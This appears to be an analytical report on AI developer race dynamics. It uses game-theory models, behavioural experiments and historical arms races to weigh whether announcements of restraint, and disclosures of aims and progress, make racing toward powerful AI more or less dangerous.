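Trager gives a numerical example in which one state, the listener, is about to act against the wishes of another, the speaker. The listener initially thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that the speaker would fight over it. A threat may make the listener back down, but it may also lead the listener to arm, find allies and go to war itself. That risk deters the speakers that would suffer most from a war from making a threat. Out of every 100 possible speakers, 46 make the threat, including all 14 that would fight. A threat therefore raises the listener's estimate to about 31 per cent, and silence lowers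 it to zero. The listener backs down 66 per cent of the time after a threat and never after silence, even though most threats are bluffs.

The effect of a statement of intent depends on how the listener is likely to react. If the listener could not usefully prepare, threats would carry no risk, so everyone would make them and nobody would learn anything from them. If the listener were very likely to prepare, a determined speaker would keep quiet and strike by surprise. Trager thinks Israel was in this position before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because a warning would probably have led Iraq to ready its air defences. Private warnings do not always work either, as Russia found in 1914.

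For AI developers, the model gives more reason to believe threats than reassurances. A developer that says it will match any rival's acceleration may provoke the rival into speeding up at once, so a developer that didn't mean it might prefer to say nothing. A promise to slow down doesn't carry that risk. Trager notes that the temptation to hide hostile plans can even make peaceful claims harder to believe. A promise of restraint might still lose the developer funding if investors believed it and took their money elsewhere, but they would first need a reason to believe it.

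The states in Trager's model are also fully rational, but real leaders may respond to words for other reasons. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder*, policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals and attend more to information that is less costly but more vivid. Words alone may therefore change beliefs more than the sceptics' models predict, though not necessarily for the better.

### What would count against the sceptics

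Even Fearon wrote that communication would seem to resolve a stag hunt easily, and he thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem. That is probably too optimistic when each side is unsure of the other's costs, as Baliga and Sjöström showed. But Fearon's view of the stag hunt means that much of the disagreement is about which game developers are playing, and evidence can help answer that question.

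Whether statements of intent change much may depend on how likely unsafe development is to end in disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. If each round stood alone, there would be no dilemma, because two unsafe players would earn 2 each and two safe players only 1 each. But over the whole race, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both once the total risk passes about 13 per cent.

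Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that for states the risk is high enough to make the race a stag hunt, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning. If superintelligence could overpower any military, as supporters of racing assume, losing control of it could destroy the state that built it. Rivals might also attack to stop the state from finishing it. Katzke and Futerman still want states to verify each other's restraint instead of trusting it, so they share some of the sceptics' doubts about statements of intent.

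Mearsheimer said in his 2006 interview that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". His interviewer offered Mikhail Gorbachev as an example, since he cut the Soviet forces best suited to a surprise attack and gradually persuaded the West that he meant no harm. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the change was in its capabilities. Rosato argues in a later book that the two superpowers still mistrusted each other then.

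A fair test therefore needs a developer that announces restraint while keeping all its chips, staff and money. If a rival responded by cancelling a planned training run, and nothing else could explain the cancellation, such as a new law or safety scare, that would count against the sceptics. By that standard, the events of 12 September 2026 prove little by themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, but the same alarming news could have persuaded each of them separately. A rival that sped up because it had heard a promise of restraint would count equally against the sceptics, since they expect such promises to make little difference either way.

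## Whether a rival acts from fear or in hope of gain

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about motive, since the same promise of restraint can calm a fearful rival and embolden an opportunistic one. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, because both buy the same chips and can say they had no choice. The motives are easier to separate in laboratory experiments, where an experimenter can remove one and see what people still do.

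### Attacks that earn nothing

*The Preemptive Strike Game*, by Simunovic, describes a game that tests whether people will attack a stranger purely in self-defence. Two players sit at separate computers, each with a red button on the screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first loses a little money, and the other player loses much more and can no longer press. Nobody earns anything by attacking, so a player who presses is probably either spiteful or afraid that the other will press first.

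Simunovic and colleagues separated these two motives in a 2013 experiment, which *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) summarises. Two players each started with 1,500 yen, and either could attack the other. An attack cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 1,000. Almost half of the players attacked, nearly all of them within the first second. In another version, only one of the two players could attack and so had nothing to fear, and only one person out of 26 attacked.

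The fear was reasonable. If each player is equally likely to be faster when both press, attacking has a higher expected payoff than waiting once the chance that the other will attack exceeds about 18 per cent. Almost half of the players attacked, so a player could expect to earn more by attacking than by waiting, even though everyone would have done best if nobody had attacked. Schelling's householder and burglar are in the same position.

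The 2017 paper reports a repeat of the game with 176 Hokkaido University students, who started with 1,000 yen and lost only 500 if attacked. This time 19 per cent attacked. With these payoffs, attacking makes sense only if the other player is more than 33 per cent likely to attack, so the attackers would have earned more by waiting. The lower rate fits fear, because players had less to lose, but it also fits spite, because an attack did less harm. This experiment had no version in which only one side could attack.

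Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, also found little spite in a longer game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and can never strike back. Across four versions of the game, they found that players did not attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would, and that mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, note that fear led up to 80 per cent of players in the earlier experiment to strike.

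These experiments distinguish fear from spite, but not from greed. Almost all the players who could attack safely left the other player alone, but they had nothing to gain by attacking. An AI developer that pulls ahead of its rivals, by contrast, may win their customers. A closer test would let one player attack safely and profit from it, and many more players would probably attack.

A lead does not always remove fear either. Abbink, Dong and Huang let players buy "rockets" over 12 rounds. A player with more rockets could safely destroy the other's earnings, but if the two were level, a strike ruined both. When one player began half a rocket ahead, strikes became much more common, even though striking cost money and earned none. The leader could lose its advantage if only the other player bought a rocket, so it had a reason to strike while it could. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals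 might speed up out of the same fear, and an observer could easily mistake that fear for greed.

Powell's declining state fights for a similar reason. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested his argument more directly in *Preventive Wars*, using a bargaining game in which one side's chance of winning a war rises between two rounds of offers. The declining side attacked less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when the two sides could communicate.

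Companies are also groups, and groups may behave differently from the individuals in most of these experiments. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) explains that in earlier studies people acted more from greed when they belonged to a group and more from fear when they faced one. If the same is true of companies, both motives could be stronger between AI developers than between two students.

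### Promises between players who want the same answer

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection to such promises with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In the main game, two players who cooperated earned 90 each and two who refused earned 70 each. If only one cooperated, the one who refused earned 80 and the cooperator earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. This is a stag hunt like the earlier one, with cooperation in place of holding back. In the version where a lone cooperator earned 0, cooperating made sense only if the partner was at least 88 per cent likely to do the same.

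In some sessions, one player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper before choosing. In others, that player chose an action before writing the message, and both players knew this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written.

| Version | Messages promising cooperation | Players who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
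|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | None | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the stag hunt, a promise raised joint cooperation from 16 to 86 per cent of pairs, though Aumann would have dismissed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders broke about nine promises in ten, and few listeners believed them. So players in the stag hunt kept their word when they expected the other player to believe them, because cooperating then gave them the highest payoff. Politeness alone does not explain the difference between the two games.

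Promises worked much less well when the sender had already chosen a move. Of the six groups that played this version, two cooperated almost throughout, two hardly at all, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. On Charness's most cautious statistical test, the results were not significantly different from those without messages. He suggests that the reversed order made players more aware that the message was self-serving. A company that announces a slowdown after signing next year's chip contracts could meet the same suspicion, because its rivals will wonder whether the announcement influenced its plans at all.

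Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much more support for Aumann. They recruited 160 people in Manchester to play one of two very similar games for ten rounds. In both games, players earned 1,000 points each if they both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. In the comparison game, a player who refused to cooperate earned 800 whatever their partner did, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. In Aumann's game, a player who refused earned 900 if their partner cooperated and 700 if not. Both partners sent messages at the same time.

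| | Comparison game | Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both kept their word after both promised to cooperate | 93% | 25% |

In the racing game's notation, *g* is the gain from racing alone and *d* is the loss from being left behind. In the comparison game *g* is zero, and in Aumann's game it is a fifth of *d*. That small gain was enough to make most mutual promises fail, which fits Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that talk works best when *g* is very small.

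But Charness then ran Aumann's game with exactly these payoffs and 24 new players, and both partners cooperated 84 per cent of the time, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. Charness's messages came from one partner instead of both, and on paper instead of a computer, and his students may have trusted each other more. Any of these could matter. Such small changes in the setting had a large effect, which is a little worrying for anyone who hopes to predict how companies will respond to a statement.

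Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model with 160 participants, 40 in each of four versions, who played a single round. About 10 per cent would earn more by arming whatever their partner did, 40 per cent would lose almost nothing by arming, and the other half had good reason to hold back if they trusted their partner. Without messages, 55 per cent armed when the theory allowed some restraint and 65 per cent when it predicted that everyone would arm, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When partners could chat freely for three minutes first, 7.5 per cent armed in each case.

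The result without messages is weak evidence on whether fear spreads from one player to the next. Half of the participants had little or nothing to lose by arming, and they alone could account for most of the 55 per cent. Even in the version meant to set off a spiral, a peaceful player who expected everyone else in that half to arm would have earned about the same by arming as by holding back. Khan suggests another explanation, that people reason through fewer steps than the theory requires.

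The effect of the chat is more surprising. About four people in each version would have earned more by arming regardless, yet only three armed, so at least one apparently gave up money to keep the peace. The chat may have created a sense of obligation as well as passing on information. Executives who answer to shareholders might feel less obliged.

Letting players see what their partners have done in the past can also reduce fear. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares this method with messages in three games. Both made cooperation more likely, and which worked better depended on the game. In all of these experiments, however, the researchers knew which players had reason to be afraid because they chose the payoffs, while governments and companies usually have to guess.

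### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build dreadnoughts, battleships with many more heavy guns than earlier ones. Baliga and Sjöström cite the historians Sontag and Wainstein for the common view that mutual distrust drove this race, rather than a desire for war on either side. Other historians see the German fleet as a bid for power at Britain's expense. They can point to the memorandum that accompanied Germany's navy law of 1900, which called for a fleet so strong that even the greatest naval power would risk its own position by fighting it.

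The number of ships each country ordered gives some idea of how it responded to the other. The table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by naval programme year, leaving out those that British dominions and colonies paid for.

| | 1906 | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Germany** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

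Britain's Liberal government, which took office at the end of 1905, ordered fewer ships than the four a year its predecessors had planned. In 1908 Germany passed a law that raised its own orders to four a year. Germany may have been taking advantage of Britain's restraint, but it also had another reason to build. The first dreadnought had made older battleships obsolete, including most of Britain's large fleet, which gave Germany a better chance of catching up.

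Britain's reaction looks more like fear. In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty received reports that German shipyards were gathering materials and starting work ahead of schedule. Ministers warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912. After a public campaign with the slogan "we want eight and we won't wait", Britain ordered eight ships in one year. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service. Germany had placed some contracts early, and Admiral Tirpitz, the head of its navy office, said this was to stop shipbuilders from raising their prices. Historians still disagree about how well founded the British fears were.

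After Britain ordered eight ships, Germany kept ordering the four a year that its law required. A rival that follows a plan fixed years earlier may seem determined to race no matter what others do, when it is just slow to change its plan.

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, tried both threatening and reassuring Germany in the same speech. He said that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany planned under its existing law, and would build two more for every one that Germany added. He also proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would give up five ships if Germany gave up the three it was expected to order in 1913. An opportunistic government would learn from the speech that building extra ships would gain it nothing, and a frightened one would learn that it could safely stop building.

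Baliga and Sjöström treat the holiday as a sincere offer from a country that would arm only if its rival seemed unfriendly. They quote Churchill's hope that "friendly, sincere and intimate conversation" might avert the danger, and say that Germany's hawkish response triggered an arms race. But the race was already several years old, so the dates do not fit this account well. Germany rejected the holiday and amended its law to add three battleships. In 1913 Germany ordered three ships and Britain five, as Churchill had expected, though Germany was building more slowly than before.

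The slowdown is hard to interpret. Churchill's ratio may have persuaded German leaders that they could not catch up, which would suggest that they had been acting in hope of gain. But the 1908 law had already provided for fewer ships from 1912, and the army was taking a growing share of German military spending. The slowdown could also mean that Germany now feared France and Russia more than it feared Britain.

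Baliga and Sjöström point out that Britain tried much the same approach in 1935, and this time Germany seemed more accommodating. The naval agreement described earlier limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British fleet, which was far more than the peace treaty of 1919 had allowed. The British worried that they could not easily judge Hitler's real strength, but thought that trusting him was worth the risk.

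Germany soon cheated on the size of its ships, declaring the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it was more than 41,000. But when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, the German surface fleet was well below the 35 per cent limit. Keeping within the limit revealed very little about his aims, since German shipyards could hardly have built up to it by then. An AI developer's promise not to exceed some amount of computing power would also reveal little if the developer could not obtain that much anyway.

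Germany rejected a friendly offer in 1912 and then slowed down, but in 1935 it accepted one and kept preparing for war. A rival's answer to an offer may therefore be weaker evidence of its motives than what it does when it has a real opportunity to take advantage.

### Signs of an AI developer's motive

If a close rival slows down in a way that others can check, a developer that responds by hiring faster or ordering more chips is probably acting in hope of gain. One that cuts back was probably racing out of fear, unless both companies had some other reason to slow down.

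If the developer carries on as before when a rival slows down, it may be determined to race whatever others do. Alternatively, it may fear a third company that has not slowed down, or doubt that the slowdown will last. Its response when a rival speeds up can help to narrow down the explanation, since a frightened developer will try to keep up and an opportunistic one may back off. If its plans stay the same whether rivals slow down or speed up, it is probably committed to racing, or its plans are as hard to change as the German navy law.

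Developers order chips and electricity long in advance, so judging their motives requires knowing when they decided to buy. Suppose a company signed a contract in March for chips to arrive in December, and its rival announced a slowdown in September. Doubling the order in October would be much stronger evidence of the company's motives than taking delivery in December, which it had agreed to before the announcement. Outsiders may not learn about such changes for months, if at all.

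The terms a developer asks for are also evidence of its motive, though they are easier to fake. A frightened developer should care most about being able to verify that others have stopped, and should be willing to accept the same checks. An opportunistic one would prefer an arrangement that slows its rivals more than itself. But a developer in second place could have both motives, and might welcome strict limits on the leader while speeding up to stay ahead of the rest.

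## Whether revealing aims also reveals progress

Developers want to know how far their rivals have got as well as what they intend, because a rival's motive matters much less to a developer that is years ahead than to one that is level with it. During the Second World War, American officials had little doubt about why Nazi Germany would want an atomic bomb, but they did not know how close it was to building one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give this uncertainty as one reason why the United States put development ahead of safety. They note that Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

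A developer that states its aims can also reveal its progress. If it announces that it will pause before its next model, rivals learn what it intends, but they can also infer that the model is close enough for a pause to matter. The plan to pause may calm a rival while the sign of progress alarms it.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ (unrelated to Baliga and Sjöström's µ) and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

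Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to its score, which is enough to beat anyone if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, but often not enough if they range from 0 to 4.

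Armstrong and colleagues worked out what *n* teams would do under three assumptions about what they know:

| What teams know | Safety level (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | µ/(*en*) |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | For the leader, Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team |

The paper supports the first case by arguing that AI researchers at the time knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build, so they effectively did not know their own capability.

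Two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2 both choose complete safety if they know nothing. A team that cut its safety level by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10 per cent risk of disaster to the half of races that it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win, while weak teams take more risks. If capabilities are public, safety levels depend only on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team can then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which it prefers to losing. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 before its rival gives up.

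| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster, nothing known | Chance of disaster, own capability known | Chance of disaster, both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publishing capabilities is very harmful for the first pair and very beneficial for the second. It does harm on average here, but the net effect depends on µ and enmity. The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams.

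| Highest capability, µ | *e* = 1, own known | *e* = 1, both known | *e* = 0.5, own known | *e* = 0.5, both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 8% | 23% | 5% | 12% |

With maximum enmity, publishing capabilities never helps, and it does harm once µ is above 1. With an enmity of 0.5, it helps until µ reaches about 1.67. The effect switches because, when capabilities vary widely, a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team rarely wins because its rival must be weak too. Two teams are also less likely to be close in capability, but that chance falls more slowly.

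More teams usually increase the chance of disaster. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, that chance is 60 per cent if teams know nothing and about 67 per cent in both other cases. Secrecy about capabilities helps very little in such a crowded race, because each team can assume that another is close behind.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up but add luck. Their racers are two states developing a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by *L* wins with probability

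1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. If it is 0, the race is a coin toss. As it grows, smaller leads are enough to win. They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one.

They use the same three information settings. Again, the race is at least as safe when neither side knows any capabilities as when each side knows only its own. In both settings, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless there was no danger to begin with, because a small sacrifice of safety gives a side a larger chance of winning.

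When capabilities are public, states compete less if they learn they are far apart and take less care over safety if they learn they are close. Decisiveness changes the size of both effects, as solving the model's equations for an enmity of 0.9 shows. Two states with equal capabilities each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Chance of disaster, level states | Chance of disaster, capabilities 1 apart |
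|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 26% | 9% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 4% |

Decisiveness matters a great deal when states' capabilities are level and hardly at all when they are far apart. Averaging over all pairs, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. As decisiveness falls and luck begins to matter, a leader that is barely ahead can no longer secure victory by trimming its precautions, so it restores them quickly, and its rival follows. States that can't see each other's capabilities respond more slowly.

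The figure of 6 applies only to those values of µ and enmity, and the harm from disclosure above it is not always large. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe the same race without luck, and at these values they give a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public. The harm from disclosure must therefore shrink again as the race becomes perfectly decisive. With a larger µ, disclosure would be more dangerous than privacy even in a race without luck.

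It is hard to say where AI development falls on this scale. Developers mostly improve on existing models, which suggests high decisiveness, and investors who expect more computing power to improve models predictably must think so too. But a new training method could still let a trailing company overtake the leader. Developers' beliefs about decisiveness are what count, and a company that boasts that its next model is sure to succeed may raise them.

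Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. This makes disaster more likely in every information setting, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If neither state knows either side's capabilities, there is no luck, and µ and enmity are as above, the chance of disaster rises from 20 per cent when only the winner's precautions count to 56 per cent when both sides' precautions count equally. AI companies are probably nearer to the second case, since several test powerful models long before anyone has won.

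### Missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to four historical cases, the clearest of which is the space race. Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower did not prioritise speed. The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. Eisenhower then revived a delayed American project, and the first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik.

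In the same month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would conclude that they were hopelessly behind and give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of real Soviet progress might have prevented this race. But even after learning it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't have been its only reason.

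South Africa hid its nuclear programme, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race. Its neighbours might not have been able to follow even if they had known. In the fourth case, countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty knowing they were far behind the nuclear powers. Some, such as Argentina and Brazil, had the technical ability to build weapons but chose not to race. The treaty also offered these countries civilian nuclear technology, and they risked retaliation if they broke it, so their distance from the leaders may have mattered less than the model implies.

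These cases show whether states hurried but don't measure safety directly, and the model assumes the link between hurrying and danger. The atomic bomb is a better example of how decisiveness affects precautions. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and of how long it would take. The United States spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it carried out the first test even though some of the scientists still worried that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, as the physicist Edward Teller had feared early on.

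### Openness about goals and openness about capabilities

News about aims has a different effect in these models because it changes enmity. If everyone knows that one developer leads another by 0.3, and enmity is 1, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Now suppose each developer learns that the other would share the benefits of winning, but learns nothing new about the other's progress. If enmity falls to 0.5 as a result, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent.

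Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which appeared four years after the race model, considers several kinds of openness separately. He thinks openness about values, goals and governance is generally good. It should help projects whose goals appeal to many people, and it may build trust and reduce the pressure to give up safety for a competitive advantage. Cooperation becomes easier the more a developer would gain from a rival's success. He suggests that developers could increase this gain by owning shares in each other or starting joint research ventures.

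He is more concerned by openness about science and source code, which would narrow the gaps between rivals as well as show them where they stand. He imagines a leader that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If competitors are less than six months behind, the leader can do the work only by giving up its lead to a less careful developer. The larger the group of close competitors, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

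Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare for what is coming, and could direct more effort to safety when the danger is greatest. But he cites the race model as a reason to think it could also make competition worse, even if it revealed nothing that helped anyone build AI.

Bostrom's advice depends on whether a developer can be open about its aims without revealing much about its progress, a question he doesn't answer. This should be fairly easy when a company publishes its charter or voting rules. It is harder when the company publishes its plans, because a plan to do something in March reveals when the company expects to be able to do it.

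### When the rival might be about to launch

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) makes the most pessimistic argument about hidden progress. In its model, two developers choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Waiting allows more safety research, but the first to deploy takes most of the value. A disaster harms both developers equally, whichever causes it.

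Suppose deploying costs 10, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each developer 100, and the winner takes everything. Allowing for the risk of disaster, deploying is profitable only if the technology is worth more than 37.5. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will go first if the technology is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 30, going first has an expected value of −6 and letting the rival go first has an expected value of −20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

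Raising the harm from a disaster to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to 262.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. The developer faces the same danger whether it leads or follows, so the danger doesn't affect its choice between them. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the suicide region without discouraging developers from entering it.

The calculation does not include uncertainty about a rival's progress. Tan adds this afterwards, arguing that developers rush partly because they cannot tell how close their rivals are, and that this uncertainty makes waiting less valuable. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could safely return to an ordinary weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring would be dangerous, because a developer that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Tan recommends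 combining monitoring with an agreement to share the winnings, so that losing is less frightening.

Adding uncertainty to the example weakens the claim that doubt removes the value of waiting. Suppose the technology is worth 30 and both developers get 0 if neither deploys. A developer that thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q* expects to lose 20*q* by waiting and 6 by going first, so it goes first only if *q* is above 30 per cent. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, that threshold would rise to 93 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters unless the developer is nearly certain that its rival will deploy.

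Tan also shows that a developer has an even stronger reason to go first if it thinks its safety work is better than its rival's. If it believes its own system would be 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, the lower threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. A company that publicises its high safety standards will not reassure a rival that considers its own standards even higher.

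### Why the models disagree

All three models imply that a developer is safer to compete with when it is far behind and everyone knows it. They disagree about how developers behave when they don't know who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability is careful, because it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Tan expects a developer that can't see its rival's progress to rush. The predictions differ because Tan's developers choose when to act and fear that a rival will act first, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their level of precaution once. Secrecy doesn't always cause rushing when timing is a choice, though, since it slowed investment in some of the preemption games between firms described earlier.

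The models also differ on whether the prospect of a worse disaster makes developers more careful. If winning is worth 100 to a team, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −100, its enmity on Armstrong and colleagues' scale is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −900, its enmity is only 0.1, because losing looks almost as good as winning by comparison. With capabilities public and µ at 0.5, this change reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 19 per cent. In Tan's model it would not affect the decision to deploy. Armstrong's teams have a reason to hold back because cutting corners creates additional danger, whereas Tan's developers assume that the danger will be there whatever they do.

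None of the three models lets developers agree to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh's model does, and in it hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy could hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Their case for secrecy is therefore strongest when developers have no prospect of an agreement, and much weaker if secrecy itself prevents one. Secrecy about capabilities may also remove a reason to build them, as it did for Baliga and Sjöström's small power, but the race models leave this effect out because they treat capabilities as fixed.

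### What a delay gives away

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement. Anthropic planned to wait at least six weeks, "from November to January", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

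The announcement was about aims, but it also revealed Anthropic's schedule. Rivals learned that Anthropic had expected to begin its training run in November and would not now begin before January. A competitor ready to start its own run in December learned that it could start first. The passage did not include the size of the run or how good Anthropic expected the model to be, so it revealed little about capability.

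Three months earlier, Anthropic had revealed much less. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote in a blog post that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, and promised to say more within weeks about how it would contribute. Rivals could learn from the post what Anthropic favoured but nothing about when it would be ready to train another model, though the promise also committed the company to very little.

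News about progress can reach rivals without any statement of aims. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland and his colleagues, who forecast AI development, responded by predicting that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Competitors could read the same estimate, so they may have learned less from Anthropic's later announcement than a rival with no other information would have.

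How the date affects a rival depends on what the rival believed before. Suppose, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that each month of lead is worth 0.1, enmity is 1 and everyone thinks a competitor is four months behind Anthropic. The leader's safety level is then 0.4. If an announcement reveals that the gap is only one month, the safety level falls to 0.1. The same announcement might also persuade the competitor that Anthropic would use its AI responsibly, but even if that halved enmity, the safety level would rise only to 0.2. Enmity would have to fall by three quarters to bring it back to 0.4. If everyone had believed the two companies were level and the announcement revealed a four-month gap, the news about progress and the reassurance about intentions would both make the race safer.

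The length of a delay is informative too. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the model, a leader with an enmity of 1 can spend exactly its lead on safety, and one with an enmity of 0.5 can spend twice its lead. A six-week delay could therefore come from a company that is six weeks ahead and would hate to lose, or from one that is three weeks ahead and would mind losing half as much. A rival that sees only the delay can't tell which, so it needs some idea of Anthropic's progress before the delay can reveal anything about Anthropic's aims.

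A developer could reveal less by adopting a standing rule, such as a fixed period of safety work before every training run, long before the rule applies to any particular model. Rivals would then learn its policy without learning its schedule. They would also want to know that the developer was following the rule, but public proof would usually involve dates. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, among the measures that Amodei wants in legislation. An embedded evaluator could see the whole schedule and publish only whether the company had kept to its rule. If the evaluator reported each time the rule took effect, however, rivals would know that another training run was near.

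## What makes a developer's statement of intent believable

A rival that knows a developer's plans and rough progress must still judge whether the developer will stick to those plans. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) accepts that nobody can detect an intention directly, and recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true. If a signal is easy to fake, requiring a sacrifice to send it can help, as long as honest developers can bear it.

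### Four kinds of cost

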